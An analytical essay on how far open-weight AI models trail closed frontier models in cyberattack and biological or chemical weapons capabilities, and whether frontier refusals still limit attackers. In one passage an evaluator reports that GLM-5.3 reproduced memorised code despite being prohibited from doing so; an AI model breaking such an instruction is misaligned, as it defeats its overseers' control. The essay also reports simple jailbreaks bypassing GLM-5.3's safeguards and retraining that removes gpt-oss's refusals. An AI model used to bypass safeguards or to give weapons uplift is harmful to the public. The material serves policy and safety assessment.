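CAISI's biology tests of GLM-5.2 do not show how far behind the model is, because CAISI graded whether it complied and how much relevant detail it gave, without checking whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. The result shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker biology safeguards than the American models. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber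 results.

### A short lag after a jump

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched models from February. It was only four months behind, but the April gains came within that period. AISI says it can't predict from this result whether open-weight models will reproduce those gains.

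AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on the simulated network in July. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten runs, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

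If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and the runs are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of completing the attack at least once. That estimate is very rough, since one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

How GLM-5.3 compares with the top US models depends on the skill. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's claim that the model scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding software flaws, just above the 83.8 percent of Mythos 5, which was about two months older. GLM-5.3 remained well behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working exploits. Counting back Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. That is hard to reconcile with Lambert's judgement that the model had reached the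 level of Mythos, unless one looks mainly at GLM-5.3's strongest skills.

A lag measured on the day an open-weight model comes out is close to its minimum, because the lag grows with every closed release until the next strong open-weight model appears. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index shortly after its launch in July and had fallen to ninth by mid-September. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, had been publishing a major model every six months. If each matched a four-month-old closed model on release, and nobody else published a better open-weight model, the lag would rise from four months to ten before the next release.

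Those intervals may be getting longer. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says Moonshot expects up to a year or more between major releases and Z.ai may postpone its next flagship to 2027. Since 19 November, Chinese companies have needed an American licence to use large clusters of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic have also become better at blocking distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers.

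In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag could grow from three to six months to about nine. That forecast depends on the restrictions working. Current scores also suggest that the gap is growing. Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index with 65 points, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. That 18-point lead is twice the one Fable 5 had over GLM-5.2 in June, though part of the difference comes from changes Artificial Analysis has since made to its tests.

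### Who can run the best open-weight models?

The best open-weight models are cheap to use through a hosting service. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved, Opus cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

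An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but retrying helps only if V4-Pro doesn't get stuck at the same step every time.

An attacker has to run a model privately to escape a hosting company's filters and bans, and the largest models need far more than an ordinary computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026). Stored at one byte per parameter, as CAISI did when it ran GLM-5.2, the model would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's new Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes, so it would take ten chips just to hold the model. A criminal group could rent that much hardware, but a person acting alone would need money and some technical skill, and would leave records with the company that rents out the chips.

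Smaller open-weight models run on a good home computer but are much weaker. Tom's Hardware gives one of them, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, 20 points on the index where Kimi K3.1 Pro has 47 and Fable 5.2 has 65. This weakens Uren's suggestion that the hacker who broke into 14 companies could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own hardware. The hacker's attacks may not have needed a high-scoring model, but the published lags of four to seven months are for models he probably could not run at home.

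## Which steps of a cyberattack have needed the strongest models?

An attacker who breaks into a company through a flaw in its software has to find the flaw, write an exploit for it, move from the first computer to the ones that matter, and do a good deal of work that involves no code. Researchers test the first three steps separately. Open-weight models caught up on two of them at different times, and still hadn't caught up on the other by the autumn of 2026.

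### Finding a flaw

Open-weight models came close to the frontier here first. The security firms Graphistry and Semgrep each tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that it performed on par with leading American models on benchmarks of security investigation and vulnerability discovery. Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had distilled the model from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without permission. Z.ai did not respond, and the allegation remains unproven. Distillation would help explain how Z.ai caught up so fast, but it would not change what an attacker can do with the model.

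Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 had slightly outscored Mythos 5 on a test called CyberGym is weaker evidence than it sounds. The journalists Baptista and Chen note that nobody had independently verified the result. They describe CyberGym as a test of identifying flaws in code, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the model is given a description of a known vulnerability and has to make the program crash. Epoch AI also suspects that CyberGym is close to its ceiling, where all good models score about the same.

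Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models didn't already score near the maximum, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations recorded in real software. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview to Anthropic's partners. But Anthropic also gave those partners up to $100 million of free usage at the same time, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

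The closest thing to a comparison between Mythos Preview and earlier AI scanners comes from curl, a very heavily audited code library. Its maintainers had reportedly used several of these scanners before Mythos Preview examined the code. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that AI was already very good at finding vulnerabilities. However, the result is weak evidence about other code, because even an excellent tool would find little in a library with few vulnerabilities left.

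Sceptics also cite the startup AISLE, which claims, according to Epoch AI, that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw in the right passage of code is much easier than finding that passage in a large program. An attacker could run a cheap model over every passage, but would then have to deal with false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 passages, five of them flawed, and a model spots four of the five. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound passages, the attacker has to sift through about 500 false reports to find the four real ones. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent, there are only about ten false reports. Testing models on flawed passages alone would not reveal this difference.

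Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This is partly because it is so good at the next step, writing exploits, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

Models' memory of existing code complicates all these tests. Irregular, a company that evaluates the cyber abilities of AI models, planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The remembered code gave an early clue in some runs and only supported a finding the model had already made in others. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even though Irregular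 had prohibited it from doing so.

Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, so this problem doesn't necessarily bias comparisons in favor of open-weight models. But tests on public code may overstate how well any model would do on a company's private software. The same caution applies to AISLE's claim if a small model's training data included discussion of the published flaws.

In the summer of 2026, attackers who were refused the best model's help in finding flaws probably lost little more than some time to false alarms.

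### Turning a flaw into a working exploit

Making a program crash gives an attacker little to use. As Anthropic explains, such a "proof-of-concept" shows only that an attacker can reach or reproduce the bug. Many older benchmarks tested only whether a model could produce one.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how much further models could go. It uses 41 flaws that Google had already fixed in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. The benchmark gives the model each fix, so the model does not have to find the flaw. The model then tries to exploit the unfixed version with the standard defences switched on, as Epoch AI notes. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws, which gives some idea of the difficulty.

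The benchmark divides the work into 16 milestones, arranged as a ladder with five tiers:

- running the part of the program that contains the flaw (two milestones)
- triggering the flaw (three)
- gaining limited control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such damage (four)
- extending that control beyond the sandbox (five)
- taking over the program, and finally running code of the attacker's choice (two)

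A model gets credit for a milestone only if an automatic check confirms it. Lee and Brumley gave each model three runs per flaw, with up to 300 actions per run, and counted the best result. For some of the models, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in the main test. The last column counts only full code execution.

| Model | Ran the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Control beyond it | Full code execution |
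|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 (open-weight) | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The open-weight models could often trigger a flaw but rarely exploit it. The public closed models got one tier further but did not get past the sandbox. More time would probably not have helped much, because models got stuck with widely varying amounts of their budget left. When Lee and Brumley sent prompts during the run telling models to keep going or submit what they had, Kimi K2.6 gained limited control on three flaws, and GLM 5.1 stayed at three.

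Better tools around the model can help more. GPT-5.5 achieved full code execution on one flaw when Lee and Brumley ran it through OpenAI's coding software. A determined attacker could likewise build better software around an open-weight model than the plain set-up in the main test, though GPT-5.5's one extra success is still far short of 18.

In May 2026, the important division at this step was between Mythos Preview and every other model tested, open or closed. Opus 4.7 could not reach the highest level, so its refusals denied attackers almost nothing there. The ability stayed scarce because Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview.

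Sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that the release of GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

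According to Epoch AI, the sceptics were misled partly because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. Models were also already close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks. On ExploitBench, where they were not, the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was clear. The evidence supports Anthropic's claim of a large improvement in building exploits, but leaves its claim about finding flaws uncertain.

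By July several closed models could do this work, but the best open-weight model still could not. UK AISI and CAISI ran ExploitBench on Kimi K3 shortly after its launch, and it achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws. The most capable models did so on an average of 20. The American models were tested with their safeguards off, but their public versions have them on. At that point, refusals therefore limited access to an ability that an attacker could not get from an open-weight model.

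Kimi K3's overall score on the benchmark was 32 percent, up from 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The increase may not reflect progress towards working exploits, because the score also gives credit for lower milestones. The first three tiers contain nine of the 16 milestones. If every milestone counts equally, a model that reached all nine on every flaw but never got past the sandbox would score 56 percent without producing a full exploit.

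Kimi K3 failed on all 41 flaws, but it might still succeed occasionally. A model with a 5 percent chance of success on each flaw would fail on all 41 about one time in eight, and an attacker who could easily retry might eventually get an exploit from it.

### GLM-5.3 reaches the top of the ladder

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic published its tests of the model at the end of September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concludes that the model can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques that failed against Claude models got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

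On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 percent), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. GLM-5.3 also looks like a real advance on Kimi K3, which failed on all 41 flaws in its test. If the two tests were equally hard, a model that succeeded in 12 percent of attempts would have less than a 1 percent chance of failing on all 41.

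Anthropic also used an internal benchmark in which models try to take control of compiled programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent of 100 tasks, and neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 succeeded on any. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6 percent for Mythos Preview and zero for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If each model attempted 100 tasks, the test is too small to separate 4 percent from 6. Even if two equally good models had four successes between them, one model would have all four about one time in eight, so the ExploitBench count deserves more weight.

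The ExploitBench figures are not directly comparable because they measure different things under different conditions. Lee and Brumley's 18 of 41 is the number of flaws that Mythos Preview exploited at least once in three runs. Anthropic's 56 of 410 is a share of attempts. The joint assessment's 20 of 41 is an average for a group of the strongest models in July, again under different conditions. GLM-5.3 would seem far behind the frontier if its 12 percent were compared with that average, which is 49 percent, but ahead if its 50 exploits were compared with Lee and Brumley's 18. Only Anthropic's test shows GLM-5.3 nearly equal to Mythos Preview.

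Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had already called for mandatory safety tests of open-weight models. According to Tom's Hardware, it was also considering a stock market listing. A report that a free rival is powerful and poorly safeguarded suits Anthropic in all three respects. Still, other evaluators agree that GLM-5.3 was unusually strong. Fasano and colleagues cite a September assessment by CAISI that ranked it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and it also achieved the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. But the claim that it nearly matches Mythos Preview needs independent replication.

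Mythos Preview was also no longer the strongest model. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. In a separate timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. GLM-5.3 thus completed fewer tasks in six hours than Mythos 5 did in two, and the gap between them grew from 76 tasks at two hours to 117 at six. Z.ai had little reason to understate its own model's performance, so this is fairly good evidence that the newest closed models kept an advantage. It also suggests that extra time does not always make up for a weaker model.

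Anthropic's researchers also tried GLM-5.3 on real software. In one session, it found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash started from public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and combined them into an exploit. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These cases show what is possible with researchers at hand, but not how often it works or whether a beginner could have done it with the same 20 minutes of attention.

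In an experiment, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, which many criminals could afford. It spent about $100,000 trying to do the same for Chrome but produced no working attacks.

The Chrome result does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's. ExploitBench tests the JavaScript engine by itself and gives the model the fix, while an attack on the whole browser has to get past further defences. The failure at that price also doesn't prove that the attack depends on the frontier model, because a frontier model would have to succeed with the same budget to show that. But the contrast between the browsers shows that "building an exploit" is too broad a category. By the autumn, an attacker could get some exploits cheaply from an open-weight model, but may still have needed the strongest closed models for better-defended targets.

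### Moving through a network

Open-weight models were further behind at long attacks that they had to carry out alone. On AISI's simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten runs, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times.

A small difference in success rate at each step can produce a large difference over a whole attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that succeeded at each step 98.7 percent of the time would complete about 65 percent of its runs, and one that succeeded 93.1 percent of the time would complete 10 percent. The average run would reach about step 26 for the first model and step 12 for the second. The real averages were higher, at steps 28.5 and 17, which suggests that the steps are not equally hard and that models fail more often at a few difficult steps late in the attack.

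If a weaker model always fails at the same step, restarting it does little to help an attacker. But the attacker needs a person or a better model only for that step, and the weaker model can do the rest.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude from a simulation that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it initial access. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the same simulation. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs on a harder AISI network, Cooling Tower, and that no other model succeeded in any.

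Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which it had to choose a route, coordinate steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It refused none of them and completed three at least once. On different sets of scenarios, closed models completed nine of ten and 12 of 12 at least once. The difference is large enough to suggest that GLM-5.3 was behind, but measuring the gap would require testing the models on the same scenarios.

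GLM-5.3's score on CyScenarioBench, the benchmark that Irregular used, can't be compared directly with the scores Epoch AI lists for other models. Epoch AI lists the percentage of runs each model completed, which was 36.7 percent for Mythos 5, 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 percent for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios, or 23 percent, but a scenario counted as complete if any run succeeded, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.3 ranks between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. If Irregular had run each scenario five times, three completed scenarios could have meant as few as three successes in 65 runs, or less than 5 percent.

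Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3 came out. UK AISI had also found GLM-5.2 further behind on networks than on narrow tasks.

All these tests measure what a model can do alone. A skilled intruder who supervises the model can complete steps it can't, so a refusal at this stage hinders that person less than the scores suggest. It hinders a beginner more, as it does someone who wants to attack hundreds of networks at once and cannot supervise each attempt.

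### The work around the software

AISI's simulated network has no defenders and skips the initial break-in, and its designers built in a route to the goal. A real intruder has to break in and avoid detection, and a criminal then has to turn the access into money. None of the evaluations above compares open and closed models on these steps.

Criminals managed these tasks before language models existed, so the tasks do not strictly require the strongest model. Some of them also let attackers skip harder technical steps. For example, a stolen password can get an attacker into a network without an exploit, and then it hardly matters which models can build one.

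The hacker Uren describes relied on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Tests by AISI and CAISI (2026) suggest that GLM-5.2 had roughly matched both models by June 2026. Someone of the same modest skill who was refused that summer could have used GLM-5.2 through a hosting service and had about as much technical help. Uren's wider point therefore holds for attacks of this kind, even if he overrated Qwen 3.6.

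## Which steps of a biological or chemical weapons project need the strongest models?

Someone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon has to work out what to do, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work and then use the result. Much of this happens away from a computer, and a failed experiment can set the project back by weeks. Because retries are slow, refusals by the strongest models could matter more here than in hacking.

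That holds only if models help with the steps where people would otherwise fail. The evidence is mostly about planning and laboratory work. None of the human trials described below tested whether a model helps anyone acquire materials or use a weapon, and at those stages suppliers, money and the risk of arrest may matter more than advice. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report notes substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the real-world risk, given the practical barriers to producing such weapons.

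### Can a model replace a teacher?

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. A trained biologist can see when cells look unhealthy and can handle samples without contaminating them, usually after learning beside someone more experienced. Sceptics argue that most would-be attackers lack this skill, not information. If they are right, a frontier model's refusal matters little, because better instructions would not help the attacker much.

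But models now do more than give instructions. A user can describe a failed experiment, or upload a photograph of it, and ask what went wrong, and answering such questions is a good part of what a teacher does.

The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested this in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the laboratory work of making a virus. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody received a protocol or any teaching beyond safety and a short course on using AI models. Participants also had to choose the right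 materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce that difference.

Models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, which required keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. That difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

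Because so few people finished, the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks, using a statistical model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to AI models makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI models could have cut the success rate by a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without them.

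The same statistical model put the effect on completing all three core tasks at 1.3-fold, whereas applying the 1.4 separately to each task would give 2.9-fold. Multiplying the 1.4 across every task in a chain would therefore overstate the effect. One likely reason is that people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others.

The results fit neither side of the argument about tacit knowledge very well. More than half of the participants without models taught themselves cell culture, which was expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that a good video can convey some tacit knowledge. The people with models struggled more at a task that depended on analysing genetic sequences and choosing the right materials, because the models often gave them wrong answers. Better models could fix this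 lack of correct information more easily than a lack of manual skill.

Conditions in the trial were also unusually favorable, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. In cell culture, participants with models needed fewer attempts, an advantage that would matter more to someone who had to pay for every failure and hide the work. On the other hand, the trial did not cover acquiring materials or setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

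### What the trial can't tell us about refusals

Hong and colleagues had no group with an open-weight model, so the 1.4-fold estimate measures the total benefit of having models, not how much more closed models help than open-weight ones.

The estimate gives a rough upper limit on what refusals could have achieved. People with an open-weight model should do at least as well as people with only the internet. If they do, the closed models' advantage over an open-weight model was at most their advantage over the internet alone, which was probably below 2.6-fold on a typical task. This limit applies only to novices using the models of mid-2025.

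Adding a group with an open-weight model would not have been enough to measure the difference between open-weight and frontier models. Suppose 20 percent of people succeed at a task with only the internet, 24 percent with an open-weight model and 28 percent with a frontier model. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between the two models, researchers would need almost 1,900 people in each group. If the difference is this modest, researchers could not afford a laboratory trial large enough to detect it.

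The trial is also more than a year old. The open-weight GLM-5.2 roughly matches GPT-5.2 in overall ability, and GPT-5.2 is newer than any model in the trial. Nobody has tested whether the two are also comparable at giving laboratory advice. If they are, the trial is now better evidence of how much an open-weight model could help a novice than of how much more the strongest models would help. No published laboratory trial with novices appears to have used models from 2026.

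### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic sets separate thresholds for help with existing chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with novel ones (CB-2). OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which resembles CB-1, applies to models that give novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological threats than they could get elsewhere.

The two kinds of project fail for different reasons. For a known weapon, somebody has already solved the scientific problems, and part of the solution is on record. A model that finds the relevant material, explains it and spots mistakes could greatly help a person with little training. But this help doesn't require original ideas, so an open-weight model trained on the same literature may provide it nearly as well. At this stage, a refusal mainly stops people who give up after one model refuses, or who can't tell that another model's answer is wrong.

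An attacker developing a novel weapon would have no record to follow and would have to propose and test designs. A beginner could not act on even a model's best suggestions, so the attackers would be trained scientists with a laboratory and money who wanted help with original research. The frontier model's lead over weaker models is most likely to matter for this work, because no textbook can replace the model's help and a slightly wrong answer may waste months of a team's time.

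Those same people have the best alternatives. They can hire experts, and they can run and retrain the largest open-weight models for the purpose. But a research project would involve many requests over a long period, which would give a developer that monitors its service more chances to notice it than a single question would. I expect refusals and monitoring to stop only a few such groups, but each group could do far more damage than a lone novice.

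Very little public evidence supports this reasoning about novel weapons. The trial above used a known procedure, and the tests below consist mostly of questions with known answers.

### How OpenAI tested its own open-weight model

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power who could retrain the model but not build one from scratch.

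They first gave the model extra training that rewarded it for complying, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little or no loss of general ability. They then trained it on biology data and taught it to use a web browser more effectively, because earlier work at OpenAI had found that browsing substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. o3 was one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other three biology tests. It fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though they had built training data for that skill. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3.

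OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, and its safety advisory group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was also below it, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do with existing open-weight models. After retraining, gpt-oss was generally the best of these models, but on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to release. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them.

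OpenAI was deciding whether to release its own product, and all but one set of the tests were its own. Even so, the study is one of the few to measure an open-weight model in the form a determined attacker would use.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was already treating one of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, while gpt-oss was below that level even after retraining. Refusals by ChatGPT Agent may therefore have denied novices help they could not get from an open-weight model.

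### What newer open-weight models can do

That advantage has probably gone. GLM-5.2 came out ten months after the gpt-oss study, and the longest recent estimates of the capability lag are also ten months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks. If a similar lag applied to ChatGPT Agent, open-weight models have now passed the level at which OpenAI first thought High safeguards were necessary in biology.

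SaferAI also reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks (tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses) or offensive cyber tasks in SaferAI's tests. That result doesn't extend to all sensitive requests, since GLM-5.2 blocked some of CAISI's sensitive biological questions. A biologist could also have honest reasons to ask for help with many dual-use tasks.

The American company Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in the autumn. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more detailed scores, comparing 13 open-weight models on four of SecureBio's tests. All the scores are percentages, and the expert figures are at or above a typical specialist's score.

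| Test | Expert reference | Best open-weight score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General laboratory biology | 33 | 59.3 | Kimi K3 |
| Advanced research problems | 14 | 47.9 | Kimi K3 |
| Practical virology (text questions only) | 21.1 | 56.4 | GLM-5.2 |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31 | 61.0 | Beam |

Much of this material is about troubleshooting failed experiments, so on paper open-weight models now provide advice that used to require a specialist. All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, and the top five scored within one percentage point of each other. An attacker who got no help from one of these models could easily switch to another that scored about as well.

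High test scores don't necessarily mean that a model will help a novice. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial had done very well on biology tests, but the novices who used them gained little. Unlike experts, novices often don't know what to ask and don't notice bad answers. Reflection AI also left closed models out of its comparison, so its scores don't show how much better frontier models are.

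The company also ran a small trial in which twenty people with no scientific or technical education had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and nobody did any laboratory work. An expert scored the plans, giving zero to nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one participant, who scored 56, accounted for about 85 percent of the Kimi K3 group's total.

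Reflection AI concludes from this that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no comparison group working without a model. If nobody could have scored above zero unaided, one person scoring 56 is worrying. With only ten people, two successes are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. The trial does suggest that most people with no background in science make no progress in an afternoon with an open-weight model.

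The company rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it does not materially add to the risk from comparable open-weight models. That may well be true, since Beam's top score on the pathogen test was only 0.3 points above GLM-5.2's. But small increases like this one can add up without any of them raising alarm (the "boiling frog" problem), and all 13 models now outscore the experts on that test.

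Most of these models will answer dangerous questions without any retraining. SecureBio's refusal benchmark, *BioTIER* (2026), includes 398 high-risk requests that a model should decline. In Reflection AI's tests, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1 percent of them, Beam 64.6 percent and gpt-oss 61.3 percent. None of the other ten models refused more than 35.9 percent. The three more cautious models still answered at least 97 percent of the benign questions, so the others could probably refuse far more high-risk requests and still answer nearly all benign ones. These extra refusals would stop some people who lack the ability to retrain a model, though not anyone who has it.

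There is less evidence on chemical weapons. Reflection AI used a public multiple-choice test of related knowledge, on which GLM-5.3 scored 78.2 percent, GLM-5.2 77.5 percent and Beam 62.4 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so if a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, GLM-5.3 knew about 71 percent of the answers and Beam about half. The test excludes anything too sensitive to publish, so a high score shows background knowledge, not an ability to guide anyone through a project. Without a human trial or a comparison with closed models, nobody can say which steps of a chemical weapons project need the strongest models. Safeguards may be weak even where they matter, since the models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot refused only about a third of requests about improvised chemical weapons.

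The results suggest that refusals by frontier models now do little to stop someone willing to use an open-weight model from getting help with planning for known biological weapons. Refusals may still matter for laboratory troubleshooting, where a more accurate answer can save weeks, but nobody has measured how much difference this makes.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives an open-weight model one safeguard that is harder to remove by retraining than refusals are. An attacker would then have to supply the missing knowledge as well as teach the model to stop refusing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

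How well filtering training data works depends on how much the developer removes. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After training both models in the same way not to refuse, they found no substantial difference in their biology performance.

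That result is evidence against halving the data more than against filtering in general. If a fact appears in 100 documents, it will still appear in about 50 after a random half is removed. The comparison also involved two different models, so some other difference between them could have hidden an effect. Wallace and colleagues suggested the result might be good news, because if less biology data did not make the model much worse, an attacker may not gain much quickly by adding more.

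Browsing is a harder problem for training-data filtering, because a model that never learned a fact can still read it on a web page or in a paper the user uploads. OpenAI has found that browsing raises biology scores considerably. Filtering should therefore work best against knowledge that is scattered or hard to find, and less well against published material, though a user who has to find that material must know what to look for.

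Filtering training data can also remove too much. SecureBio counts 149 of its 398 high-risk requests as legitimate research that someone could exploit, and a model trained without that material would be less useful to medical researchers. The developer of a closed model can restore access for a biologist whose identity it has checked, but a developer that filters an open-weight model has to make the same choice for every user.

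Open-weight developers do not seem to be filtering their training data as much as they could. The filters Reflection AI describes for Beam mainly removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and the company says it will add filters for individual harms in future training. Beam later ranked first on the pathogen test.

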